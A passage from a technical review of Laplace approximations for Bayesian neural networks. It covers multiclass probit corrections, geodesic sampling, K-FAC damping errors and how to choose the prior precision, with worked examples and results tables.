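That guarantee doesn't hold for the common multiclass version, which divides each logit by its own factor before the softmax. Take two classes with logits of 4 and 3 and variances of 16 and 0. Their difference has a mean of 1 and a variance of 16, so the two-class formula gives the first class a probability of 0.59. Dividing each logit separately gives 1.48 and 3, which lowers the first class's probability to 0.18. Separate division also ignores correlations between logits. If logits of 4 and 0 share the same random error, their difference is always 4, so the first class's probability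 should stay at 0.982. With an error variance of 16, separate division lowers it to 0.815.

The Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. It matches the two in logit coordinates, where a Dirichlet looks more like a Gaussian. For logits whose means $m_k$ sum to zero and whose variances are $v_k$, the Dirichlet's parameters are

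$$\alpha_k=\frac1{v_k}\left(1-\frac2C+\frac{e^{m_k}}{C^2}\sum_{l=1}^{C}e^{-m_l}\right),$$

and the average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. This is fast even with many classes, and it gives a whole distribution over the probabilities instead of only their average.

The bridge can be very inaccurate when the variance is large. With two classes, the formula reduces to $\alpha_1=(1+e^m)/v$ and $\alpha_2=(1+e^{-m})/v$. The variance cancels when computing the Dirichlet's mean, so the mean equals the MAP probability. In the example, the parameters are 55.6 and 1.02 for the first input, and 3.47 and 0.06 for the second. The Dirichlet is wider for the unusual input, but its mean is still 0.982, while the correct average is 0.819. Some implementations reduce this error by rescaling the logits and variances first. Without this correction, using only the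 mean in the two-class case gives none of the benefit of the Laplace approximation.

### ReLU networks far from the data

Kristiadi and colleagues used the probit formula to study confidence on inputs very far from the training data. They built on a 2019 theorem by Hein and others about ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear. If an input is multiplied by a growing number $\delta$, it eventually stays within one linear piece. The logits then grow in proportion to $\delta$, and for almost every input the confidence approaches 1, so confidence can be very high even on inputs unlike any in the training data.

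With a Gaussian over the weights, the standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to $\delta$. If the logit is $\delta a$ and its standard deviation is $\delta s$, the probit formula gives

$$\frac{\delta a}{\sqrt{1+\pi\delta^2s^2/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{a}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}}\approx 1.6\,\frac as .$$

The corrected logit therefore levels off, and confidence stays below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved this for a Gaussian over all the weights and for one over the last layer alone. In the last-layer case, with MAP weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the limit is at most

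$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the covariance's smallest eigenvalue, the variance in the direction that the data determine best. As training data accumulate, this variance shrinks and the bound moves towards 1.

The theorem rules out certainty but does not guarantee low confidence. In the two-input example, if the logits and their standard deviations grow in exact proportion, the predicted probabilities approach 0.998 and 0.83, which are higher than the original values of 0.967 and 0.815. The proof covers only two classes and networks made of linear pieces, and it uses the linearised logits and the probit formula instead of the exact average.

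A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but it lowers confidence on ordinary inputs as well. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance by rewarding accurate probabilities on validation images and uncertain predictions on images of random noise. They then tested the networks on noise images with the pixel values multiplied by 100 or 2,000, which is a favourable test for a method tuned on noise. The average confidence on these images was:

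| Training data | MAP | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | K-FAC Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 98.9% | 97.6% | 50.6% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| MNIST digits | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 55.6% |

Last-layer Laplace came close to even odds in the two-class case, but its confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96 to 76 per cent. It failed completely on the ten-class MNIST network, so the two-class result does not reliably extend to more classes. Its great advantage was speed. It took 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the MAP network and 151 for K-FAC with 20 sampled networks.

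### Samples that follow the valley

An alternative to linearising the network is to change where the weight samples fall. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, treat the loss as height above the space of weights. They draw a step from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and use it as the starting velocity of a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface, from the MAP weights. Climbing uses up some of the path's length, so a path that meets a steep slope covers less distance in weight space, and the curvature of the surface tends to turn it back towards low loss.

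They tested this on a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits:

| Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 95.0% | 0.167 | 1.1% |
| Ordinary samples | 88.7% | 0.871 | 42.1% |
| Linearised | 94.9% | 0.204 | 6.3% |
| Geodesic samples | 96.7% | 0.115 | 2.5% |

The geodesic samples gave the best accuracy and NLL, though not the best ECE. They also had a better NLL than ordinary or linearised Laplace on six small tabular datasets, and the results depended little on tuning the prior precision. However, sampling takes a lot of computation because each sample requires solving a differential equation, and every evaluation uses a gradient and a Hessian-vector product over the training data. Bergamin and colleagues therefore kept the networks small. Computing the loss on random batches reduces the work, but it worsened the NLL on the digits to 0.170.

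The geodesics also introduce a bias, as Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric*. Suppose there is one weight and the loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the posterior is a standard Gaussian and ordinary Laplace is exact. A draw of 2 should give $\theta=2$, but the geodesic travels a distance of 2 along the parabola and reaches only $\theta\approx1.53$. The samples are too close to the MAP estimate, and more data doesn't remove the error.

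Yu and colleagues measure distance with the Fisher matrix plus the prior precision instead of the height of the loss. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this matrix is the same everywhere, so the paths are straight and the method agrees with ordinary Laplace. On a regression problem with a network of ten hidden units, the NLL was 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the earlier geodesics and 0.13 for a long simulation of the true posterior. A sample took 243 evaluations instead of 6,678, or 0.8 seconds instead of 34. But when the training inputs had a gap, the two kinds of geodesic performed about equally well and both were worse than the simulation. Each evaluation also inverts a matrix with one row per weight, which becomes impossible for large networks, so Yu and colleagues still recommend the biased version for those.

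*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* replaces the single long step with a random walk. After each small step, it recomputes the GGN and moves only in directions that change the training predictions, so the walk follows the valley as it bends. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking one step. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 270,000 weights, the walk reached 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.3 per cent for linearised prediction and 71.7 per cent for ordinary samples. All three used the same prior precision, so tuning it separately for each might have narrowed the gap. The walk takes a constant multiple of the time needed for ordinary sampling with the full GGN. Using K-FAC or a diagonal approximation to save time would break the property that keeps the walk in the valley.

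*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) describes a method for generating weights without using the curvature. The method repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in a fixed random direction, then uses gradient descent to bring the loss back down. A second network learns to compress the resulting paths and can then generate new weights quickly. Collecting the paths took 10,000 gradient steps for one small regression problem.

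The method had the best NLL on MNIST, 0.12 compared with 0.17 for an ensemble, and on CIFAR-10, where it varied only the last two layers. Its calibration was not consistently better. The comparison with Laplace methods is hard to trust, because Bergamin's geodesics scored 1.11 on MNIST here and 0.115 in the original experiments. Reichlin and colleagues acknowledge that their Laplace scores are worse than those in other studies and suggest that differences in training and network size are the reason. Another problem is that the length and number of the pushes determine how far the samples spread, so the spread doesn't directly measure how much the data constrain the weights.

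David's low-rank method bends its samples with much less computation, because it reuses the same directions across the valley along the whole path. Recomputing them at every point took an extra 89 minutes per network and hardly changed the predictions. When David fine-tuned a network on a small dataset, following the path more than doubled the variation between sampled outputs but did not improve the NLL over samples centred on the end of the path. In a simple regression test, the paths left the valley and reached noticeably higher training loss. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling had a better NLL and about the same ECE, and on ImageNet it was better on both.

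*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) extends the geodesic approach from classifiers to generative models, with the aim of making them reproduce less of their training data.

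## What damping does to the posterior

Damping means adding a positive constant to the diagonal of a curvature matrix before inverting it. It is easy to confuse with the prior precision $\lambda$, which a Laplace approximation adds in the same place. This confusion matters with K-FAC because a common way of adding the constant to its two factors can make some posterior variances dozens of times too small.

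### Prior, stabiliser or shrinkage

People add a constant to the curvature for three purposes. It can be the prior precision, which is part of the model and should match the weight decay used in training. It can be a stabiliser, added only because computers can't reliably invert a matrix with eigenvalues near zero. Or it can be shrinkage, which deliberately narrows the posterior, usually because networks sampled from a wide one predict badly.

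A Laplace approximation rarely needs a stabiliser, because the prior precision $\lambda$ already keeps every eigenvalue above zero. If a program adds one, it should be much smaller than the prior's contribution, whose size depends on how the curvature is scaled. In the earlier example with 50,000 images and $\lambda=5$, the prior adds only 0.0001 to the average curvature. A stabiliser as small as 0.001 therefore raises the effective prior precision from 5 to 55. In directions that the data don't constrain, this reduces the posterior standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.13.

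Damping comes from optimisation, where a constant that is too large does less harm. K-FAC optimisers divide the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction. With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.01, the step has length 100, probably far beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Adding a damping constant of 1 to the curvature shortens the step to 0.99. If that is too short, training takes more steps but can still reach the same minimum. In a posterior, the same constant cuts the variance from 100 to 0.99, and if that is too small, no later step corrects it.

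*Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how K-FAC optimisers adjust the damping constant during training. They compare the actual change in the loss with the change the quadratic model predicted, then lower the damping when the two agree and raise it otherwise. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out that the constant may also need to be large because the approximation can wrongly assign low curvature to some directions. The value at the end of training therefore depends on how well the quadratic model predicted recent changes in the loss, and is not an estimate of $\lambda$.

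In *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017) train a Gaussian over the weights with K-FAC steps. They call the prior's contribution to the damping "intrinsic damping" and anything added for stability "extrinsic damping". In the pseudocode of *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018), which refines the method, only the intrinsic damping affects the sampled weights, while the optimiser's step uses the sum of both.

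Other papers don't distinguish damping from the prior. *BayesQ* (2025), a method for storing weights with fewer bits, describes one $\lambda$ as both a damping term that stabilises inversion and a Gaussian prior. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) calls the Laplace precision matrix a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. Treating the two as one is harmless if $\lambda$ is the prior precision and the program adds it to the whole matrix.

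### Adding the prior to Kronecker factors

For one layer, let $A$ be the input factor and $G$ the gradient factor, with the number of examples already multiplied into one of them. The correct precision matrix is $A\otimes G+\lambda I$, which is generally not a Kronecker product, so one can't invert it by inverting each factor. The eigenvectors solve the problem. Write $A=U_AD_AU_A^{\top}$ and $G=U_GD_GU_G^{\top}$, where $D_A$ and $D_G$ are diagonal. The columns of $U_A\otimes U_G$ are orthonormal, and the identity matrix is the same in any orthonormal coordinates, so

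$$A\otimes G+\lambda I=(U_A\otimes U_G)\,(D_A\otimes D_G+\lambda I)\,(U_A\otimes U_G)^{\top}.$$

For each pair of eigenvalues $a$ and $b$ of the two factors, the precision is $ab+\lambda$. To sample a weight matrix, one draws standard normal numbers $Z_{ij}$, divides each by the square root of its precision and rotates the result back:

$$W=W_{\text{MAP}}+U_G\,M\,U_A^{\top},\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{Z_{ij}}{\sqrt{a_jb_i+\lambda}}.$$

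The computation grows with the layer's width at the same rate as inverting the factors. Storing the eigenvalues takes only 8,192 extra numbers for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

The common shortcut, which Ritter and colleagues used in the first K-FAC Laplace approximation, adds $\sqrt\lambda$ to each factor instead:

$$(A+\sqrt\lambda I)\otimes(G+\sqrt\lambda I)=A\otimes G+\lambda I+\sqrt\lambda\,(A\otimes I+I\otimes G).$$

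This is a Kronecker product, but the precision for each pair becomes $(a+\sqrt\lambda)(b+\sqrt\lambda)$, which exceeds the correct value, $ab+\lambda$, by $\sqrt\lambda\,(a+b)$. For $a=100$, $b=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$, the correct precision is $1+1=2$, while the shortcut gives $101\times1.01\approx102$. The variance is therefore about 51 times too small and the standard deviation about 7 times too small.

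The error remains even if the data provide no information. If $b$ is zero, these weight changes have no effect on the loss, so the posterior should keep the prior's precision of 1, but the shortcut gives 101. The result also depends on how the code splits the number of examples between the two factors, which is an arbitrary choice. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the averaged input and gradient factors have eigenvalues of 1 and 0, respectively. Multiplying the input factor by 10,000 gives a precision of 10,001, multiplying the gradient factor by 10,000 gives 2, and multiplying each by 100 gives 101, although the correct precision is 1 in every case.

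Martens and Grosse introduced a balancing constant $\pi$ that removes this dependence. In the form given by *Simulations of state-of-the-art fermionic neural network wave functions with diffusion Monte Carlo* (2021), one adds $\sqrt{\pi\lambda}$ to $A$ and $\sqrt{\lambda/\pi}$ to $G$, where $\pi$ is the average eigenvalue of $A$ divided by that of $G$. If 100 and 0.01 were the averages, $\pi$ would be 10,000 and the precision would be 4, only twice the correct value. But a layer has one $\pi$ and many pairs of eigenvalues. If both factors have eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, then $\pi=1$ and balancing changes nothing:

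| Input eigenvalue | Gradient eigenvalue | Correct precision | Damped precision | Variance too small by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,001 | 10,201 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 102 | 51 times |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2 | 102 | 51 times |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0001 | 1.02 | 2% |

The shortcut is therefore accurate where both factors are large or both are small. It fails for weight changes that combine a common input pattern with an output that barely affects the loss, or a rare input pattern with an output that strongly affects the loss. A Laplace approximation should assign the most uncertainty to rare patterns.

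The shortcut persists partly because the correct version looks harder than it is. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) states that the inverse has no closed form and approximates the covariance with a Kronecker product, although the eigenvectors give the inverse exactly. The inverse is still exact with a separate $\lambda$ for each layer, but a separate prior precision for every weight requires an approximation because the prior is no longer diagonal in the eigenvector basis. *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (2024) derives the closest diagonal replacement, which gives each eigenvector an average of the individual precisions, weighted by its squared entries. With a single output, an eigenvector of $(0.8, 0.6)$ and prior precisions of 1 and 10, the replacement precision is $0.8^2\times1+0.6^2\times10=4.24$.

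### Very small and very large prior precisions

Even when a program adds $\lambda$ correctly, its size can determine the predictions. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the nine training examples constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. The output variance is $2/(18+\lambda)$ for the familiar input (1, 1) and $2/\lambda$ for the unfamiliar input (1, −1). The table also shows the probability that the probit formula would give if these were the variances of a two-class logit with a mean of 4:

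| $\lambda$ | Variance, familiar | Variance, unfamiliar | Probability, familiar | Probability, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 20,000 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, linearised predictions approach even odds for any input whose output depends on an unconstrained direction. In a large network, these inputs can include ordinary test images. As $\lambda$ grows, the Gaussian shrinks to a point and the predictions return to those of the trained network. A useful $\lambda$ lies between these extremes.

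Small values of $\lambda$ distort the outputs of sampled networks more. In the network with output $w_1w_2$, whose correct output is about 1, the sampled outputs average 0.99 with $\lambda=100$, 0.49 with $\lambda=1$ and about −49 with $\lambda=0.01$.

These limits assume that $\lambda$ changes only in the posterior, after training. Retraining the network with a very large $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero. For the single logit with 8 successes in 10 trials, a prior precision of 1,000 moves the predicted probability from 0.71 to 0.50.

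### When damping helps and when it harms

Two papers led by Alexander Immer seem to disagree about the shortcut. In the paper on linearised prediction, Immer and colleagues call damping necessary to limit underfitting when predicting with sampled networks. They compared samples from the correct K-FAC posterior with samples from the damped one:

| Data and network | Accuracy: MAP | Correct | Damped | NLL: MAP | Correct | Damped |
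|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.4% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 0.02 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 91.4% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed layers | 77.4% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 0.68 | 1.27 | 0.66 |
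| CIFAR-10, fully convolutional | 80.9% | 21.7% | 80.8% | 0.61 | 2.11 | 0.59 |

Damping greatly improved the accuracy of the networks with convolutional layers but barely improved that of the fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10, the damped samples were better calibrated than linearised predictions from the correct posterior. Their ECE was 1.2 per cent for the mixed network and 5.2 per cent for the fully convolutional one, compared with 4.3 and 8.4 per cent for the linearised predictions. Immer and colleagues suggest that damping explains why the original K-FAC Laplace approximation had seemed to avoid severe underfitting.

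The experiment doesn't show that samples need this particular form of damping. Immer and colleagues trained each network with several values of $\lambda$ and chose the best one for each prediction method on validation data. In this design, a larger $\lambda$ would have narrowed the posterior but also changed the trained weights, whereas damping narrows the posterior without changing them. Raising $\lambda$ only in the posterior might work as well. Immer and colleagues object that the trained weights would then no longer be the MAP estimate, but the same objection applies to damping, which also gives the posterior a precision that training did not use.

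The second paper, *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, advises against damping. It uses the curvature during training to estimate the marginal likelihood, and adjusts each layer's $\lambda$ to increase it. Repeating the procedure with the shortcut made every network worse:

| Data and network | Accuracy, correct | Accuracy, damped | NLL, correct | NLL, damped |
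|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.4% | 95.9% | 0.053 | 0.141 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 89.8% | 84.1% | 0.305 | 0.444 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 92.1% | 89.5% | 0.233 | 0.296 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 80.5% | 76.4% | 0.644 | 0.690 |

The paper reports a loss of accuracy of up to 4 percentage points in its text, but its figures show a loss of 5.7 points for the fully connected FashionMNIST network. Compared with networks whose $\lambda$ came from validation data, all five damped networks were less accurate and all five undamped networks were more accurate.

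The formula for the marginal likelihood may explain why. Under the Laplace approximation, its logarithm includes a penalty for each direction, equal to half the logarithm of the posterior precision divided by the prior precision. If $a=100$ and $b=0$, the data haven't narrowed the posterior, so the correct penalty is zero for every $\lambda$. With the shortcut, the penalty is 2.31 when $\lambda=1$ and 1.97 when $\lambda=4$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 therefore increases the estimated log marginal likelihood by 0.34 for each such direction, when it should make no difference. A layer can have thousands of these directions, and their combined effect can push $\lambda$ too high. The network then trains with too much regularisation, which could account for the lower accuracy.

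The two findings are compatible because they concern different uses of the same matrix. Many networks sampled from the correct posterior no longer fit the data, and damping offsets this error by making the posterior too narrow. The marginal likelihood estimate has no such error, so damping only makes it less accurate, and the resulting $\lambda$ then affects the rest of training. In *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Singh, Farrell-Maupin and Faghihi (2024) also use Bayesian evidence, to choose between networks that imitate simulations of porous insulation and burning rocket fuel. They add the prior exactly instead of using damping, which would distort the prior's effect.

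Damping is mostly unnecessary with linearised prediction. When Immer and colleagues used the two together, the NLL was within 0.003 of the undamped result on all six networks. Damping sometimes made unfamiliar images harder to detect. The chance that an unfamiliar image received a more uncertain prediction than a familiar one fell from 97 to 92 per cent for the fully connected MNIST network, and from 96 to 91 per cent for the convolutional FashionMNIST network. It rose slightly for the fully connected FashionMNIST network and hardly changed for the other three.

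## Choosing the prior precision, and fitting from few examples

The weight decay used in training implies a value for the prior precision λ, but people choose weight decay for accuracy, so the implied λ may give a posterior of the wrong width. Someone who downloads a trained network may not know its weight decay. People therefore often choose λ after training, either by maximising the marginal likelihood of the training data or by minimising the NLL on held-out data.

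### Maximising the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training labels, averaged over the prior:

$$p(\mathcal D\mid\lambda)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\lambda)\,d\theta.$$

The average is highest at an intermediate value of λ. If λ is very small, the prior spreads over a huge range of weights, few of which fit the data. If λ is very large, the prior concentrates on weights near zero, which also fit badly.

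The Taylor expansion behind the Laplace approximation also gives an estimate of this integral. Let $d$ be the number of weights and $G$ the GGN summed over the training data, without the prior. The factors of $2\pi$ cancel, which leaves

$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\lambda)\approx \log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta_{\text{MAP}})-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2+\frac d2\log\lambda-\frac12\log\left|G+\lambda I\right|.$$

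The first term measures how well the trained network fits the data, and it stays constant if the weights are fixed. The second favours a small λ, especially when the weights are large. If $\gamma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$, the last two terms combine into $-\tfrac12\sum_i\log(1+\gamma_i/\lambda)$. This is the penalty from the previous section, and it favours a large λ. Setting the derivative to zero shows where the two effects balance:

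$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\lVert\theta_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2}\sum_i\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\lambda}.$$

Each fraction is close to 1 if the data determine that direction and close to 0 if they don't, so the sum roughly counts the determined directions. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the eigenvalues are 18 and 0. If both trained weights are 0.5, their squared norm is 0.5 and the solution is λ ≈ 1.8. The direction with no curvature doesn't affect the result.

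The procedure for a finished network is:

1. Compute the curvature in one pass over the training data and find its eigenvalues. With K-FAC, these are products of the two factors' eigenvalues.
2. Evaluate the formula on a grid of λ values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, or follow its gradient with respect to log λ.
3. Keep the λ with the highest value and add it to the eigenvalues.

The first step needs all the data because the log-determinant, unlike the loss, isn't a sum over examples. After that, trying another λ only takes a sum over eigenvalues.

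*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* instead adjusts λ during training, so that the weights adapt to it. Its image experiments made 100 small updates to λ every ten epochs. With K-FAC, training took about twice as long, which is only enough time for cross-validation to try two settings. On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained this way reached 86.1 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 0.595, compared with 83.7 per cent and 1.060 for one with previously published settings. These results mainly test λ as weight decay, and don't show that the same λ gives a finished network a posterior of the right width.

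### Minimising the loss on held-out data

The alternative is to judge each λ by its predictions:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the network didn't see in training.
2. For each λ on a grid, compute the posterior and the averaged class probabilities for these examples.
3. Keep the λ with the lowest average NLL.

The examples used to choose the prior precision λ must be new to the network. On training images that it classifies correctly with high confidence, uncertainty about the weights usually makes the NLL worse, so the largest λ on the grid would score best. Accuracy is a poor substitute for NLL because changing λ often leaves the predicted classes almost unchanged.

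Held-out tuning can compensate for errors in the curvature because it tests the final probabilities, but it requires new predictions for every λ. The main trade-off, according to Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, is that tuning for a predictive score often gives better predictions, while the marginal likelihood takes less computation because it doesn't require inverting the curvature. In their comparison on noisy points from a sine curve, neither approach was clearly better. Tuning for NLL gave the better result in nine of 16 combinations of curvature, prediction method and search method.

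### A mismatch with generalisation

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object that the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the training data, while users need a posterior that predicts new data. To show the difference, they split it into a series of predictions, each made after seeing only the earlier examples:

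$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\lambda)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\;\text{examples }1\text{ to }n-1,\;\lambda).$$

The last terms resemble the task of predicting new data, but the first terms, which are predictions from almost no data, count just as much.

As a result, the marginal likelihood can fall sharply while the predictions stay the same. For 100 measurements of one quantity, with an average of 1 and a noise variance of 1, lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the posterior mean by only 0.0001 but lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2.3. With 1,000 such quantities, the drop would be 2,300.

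Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated the resulting bias towards simple models with data generated from waves of nine frequencies. From about 50 training examples onwards, a model with all nine frequencies predicted new points better than a model with three, but the three-frequency model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 examples. Similarly, if the best weights are large and some smaller weights fit moderately well, the marginal likelihood may be highest for a λ that makes the best weights very improbable. Lotfi and colleagues expect this bias to disappear as data accumulate.

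The Laplace estimate has a further bias because it includes only one mode. In another of their examples, the data depend on $\sin(w)$, so equally good values of $w$ recur every $2\pi$. The prior is uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the prior density but doubles the number of good values, so the true marginal likelihood hardly changes. The Laplace estimate halves because it includes only one of these values. This bias also favours narrow priors, and therefore a large λ.

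Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 image classifiers of different sizes. On CIFAR-100, with the prior precision λ fixed at 100, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As λ fell to 0.001, the correlation became negative, even though changing λ had little effect on accuracy.

This is strong evidence against using the marginal likelihood to compare architectures at an arbitrary λ, but weaker evidence against using it to choose λ. When Lotfi and colleagues chose λ this way, the correlation across all 25 networks became positive, and it was higher with a separate λ for each layer. With a single λ, it stayed negative among the convolutional networks without residual connections. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* had tuned λ for each layer and found a rank correlation of 97 per cent on both CIFAR datasets, so the two papers'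 results conflict less than their conclusions do.

As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms of the marginal likelihood. It measures how well a posterior fitted to part of the training data predicts the rest. This measure correlated positively with accuracy for both large and small λ. They expect it to help most on small datasets, but call it a partial remedy because hyperparameters can still overfit the data they are tuned on. That risk is small with a single λ and grows with the number of separate values. A finished network has already been trained on all the training data, so using this method would require retraining it on only part of the data.

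### Unfinished training and normalisation layers

The formula for the marginal likelihood assumes that training has reached a minimum. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, found that violating this assumption can lead to a very poor choice of λ. Their solution uses the linearised network, whose regularised loss is convex and so has a single minimum that an optimiser can find:

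1. Linearise the trained network and compute the curvature once.
2. For the current λ, find the weights that minimise the linearised network's regularised loss.
3. Use the squared norm of these weights in the marginal likelihood formula, and choose a new λ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until λ settles.
5. Use the new λ for the variance of the predictions, but keep the original network's outputs as their mean.

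*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, shows that in a small residual network, the linearised network's best weights were much closer to zero than the trained weights. Using the trained weights therefore makes the squared norm too large, λ too small and the posterior too wide. If the correct squared norm is a quarter of the one used, λ should be about four times larger, as long as the data determine the relevant directions well. In a simple regression problem, the uncorrected method gave error bars wider than the spread of the measurements.

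Normalisation layers create another problem. Batch normalisation divides activations by their standard deviation, so multiplying the weights before it by a positive number $k$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The regularised loss then has no minimum, because shrinking these weights always reduces the penalty without affecting the fit. Their final size depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

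The size of the normalised weights still affects the Laplace approximation. Doubling them halves the output's derivatives with respect to them and divides the corresponding curvature by four. A single λ can't adjust to this without also changing the prior for all the other weights. Antorán and colleagues therefore use a separate λ for each normalised group, which usually means one per layer. If the weights in a group double, the chosen λ for that group falls to a quarter, and the predictions stay the same.

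They tested both changes on networks with at most 46,000 weights, using the full curvature matrix, and on ResNet-50 with K-FAC. These are some of the test NLLs:

| Network | Original norm, one λ | Original norm, λ per layer | Corrected norm, one λ | Corrected norm, λ per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Residual network, digits | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
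| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, batch normalisation | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, no normalisation | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

The U-Net's values are negative because it predicts continuous quantities, whose probability densities can exceed one. The mean outputs are the same across each row, so all the improvement comes from a better λ. Correcting the norm helped the classifiers most, while using a separate λ for each layer helped a lot mainly for the U-Net. A simpler version of the linearised model reduced the NLL of the two ResNet-50 networks further, to 0.109 and 0.096, although the theory behind it covers only the network with batch normalisation.

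The predictions from the original and corrected methods differed more as the number of training steps increased, so training for longer is not a substitute for the correction.

The table compares ways of computing the marginal likelihood, so it doesn't show whether the corrected version is better than held-out tuning. Held-out tuning doesn't use the norm of the weights or require the network to be at a minimum of the loss. But a single λ chosen on held-out data can't correct the relative scales of different layers either.

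Antorán Cabiscol also proposes a diagonal g-prior, which has only one free parameter. It makes each weight's prior precision proportional to that weight's curvature, so the two change together when the weights are rescaled. Weights with no curvature, such as those attached to inactive units, need a small positive value instead.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

Networks without normalisation layers have a different scaling problem. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ doesn't change the network's function. Pal and Rai (2026) showed in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that this rescaling changes the λ chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood.

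Their simplest case is the model $f(x)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$ with positive weights and inputs. Let $\kappa$ be the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance, and let $q=(\alpha a)^2+(c/\alpha)^2$ be the squared norm of the rescaled weights. The marginal likelihood is then highest at

$$\lambda=\frac{-\kappa q+\sqrt{\kappa^2q^2+4\kappa}}{2}.$$

With $\kappa=1$ and $a=c=1$:

| Scale factor $\alpha$ | Weights | Squared norm | Chosen λ | Output variance at $x=1$ |
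|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3 and 0.33 | 9.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The data determine one direction in both cases, but the larger norm leads to a smaller λ. Even if λ stayed at 0.41, the output variance would still rise to 0.96.

Pal and Rai solve this problem by putting every network into a standard form before fitting the Gaussian. In the simplest version, they rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. This turns the weights 3 and 0.33 back into 1 and 1. In a deeper network, rescaling one unit affects the balance of its neighbours, so the algorithm sweeps through the units repeatedly until the changes are negligible. Other versions make one side larger than the other, and one can choose between them using the marginal likelihood. Pal and Rai have not proved that the sweeps always converge, but the sweeps converged in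 every experiment.

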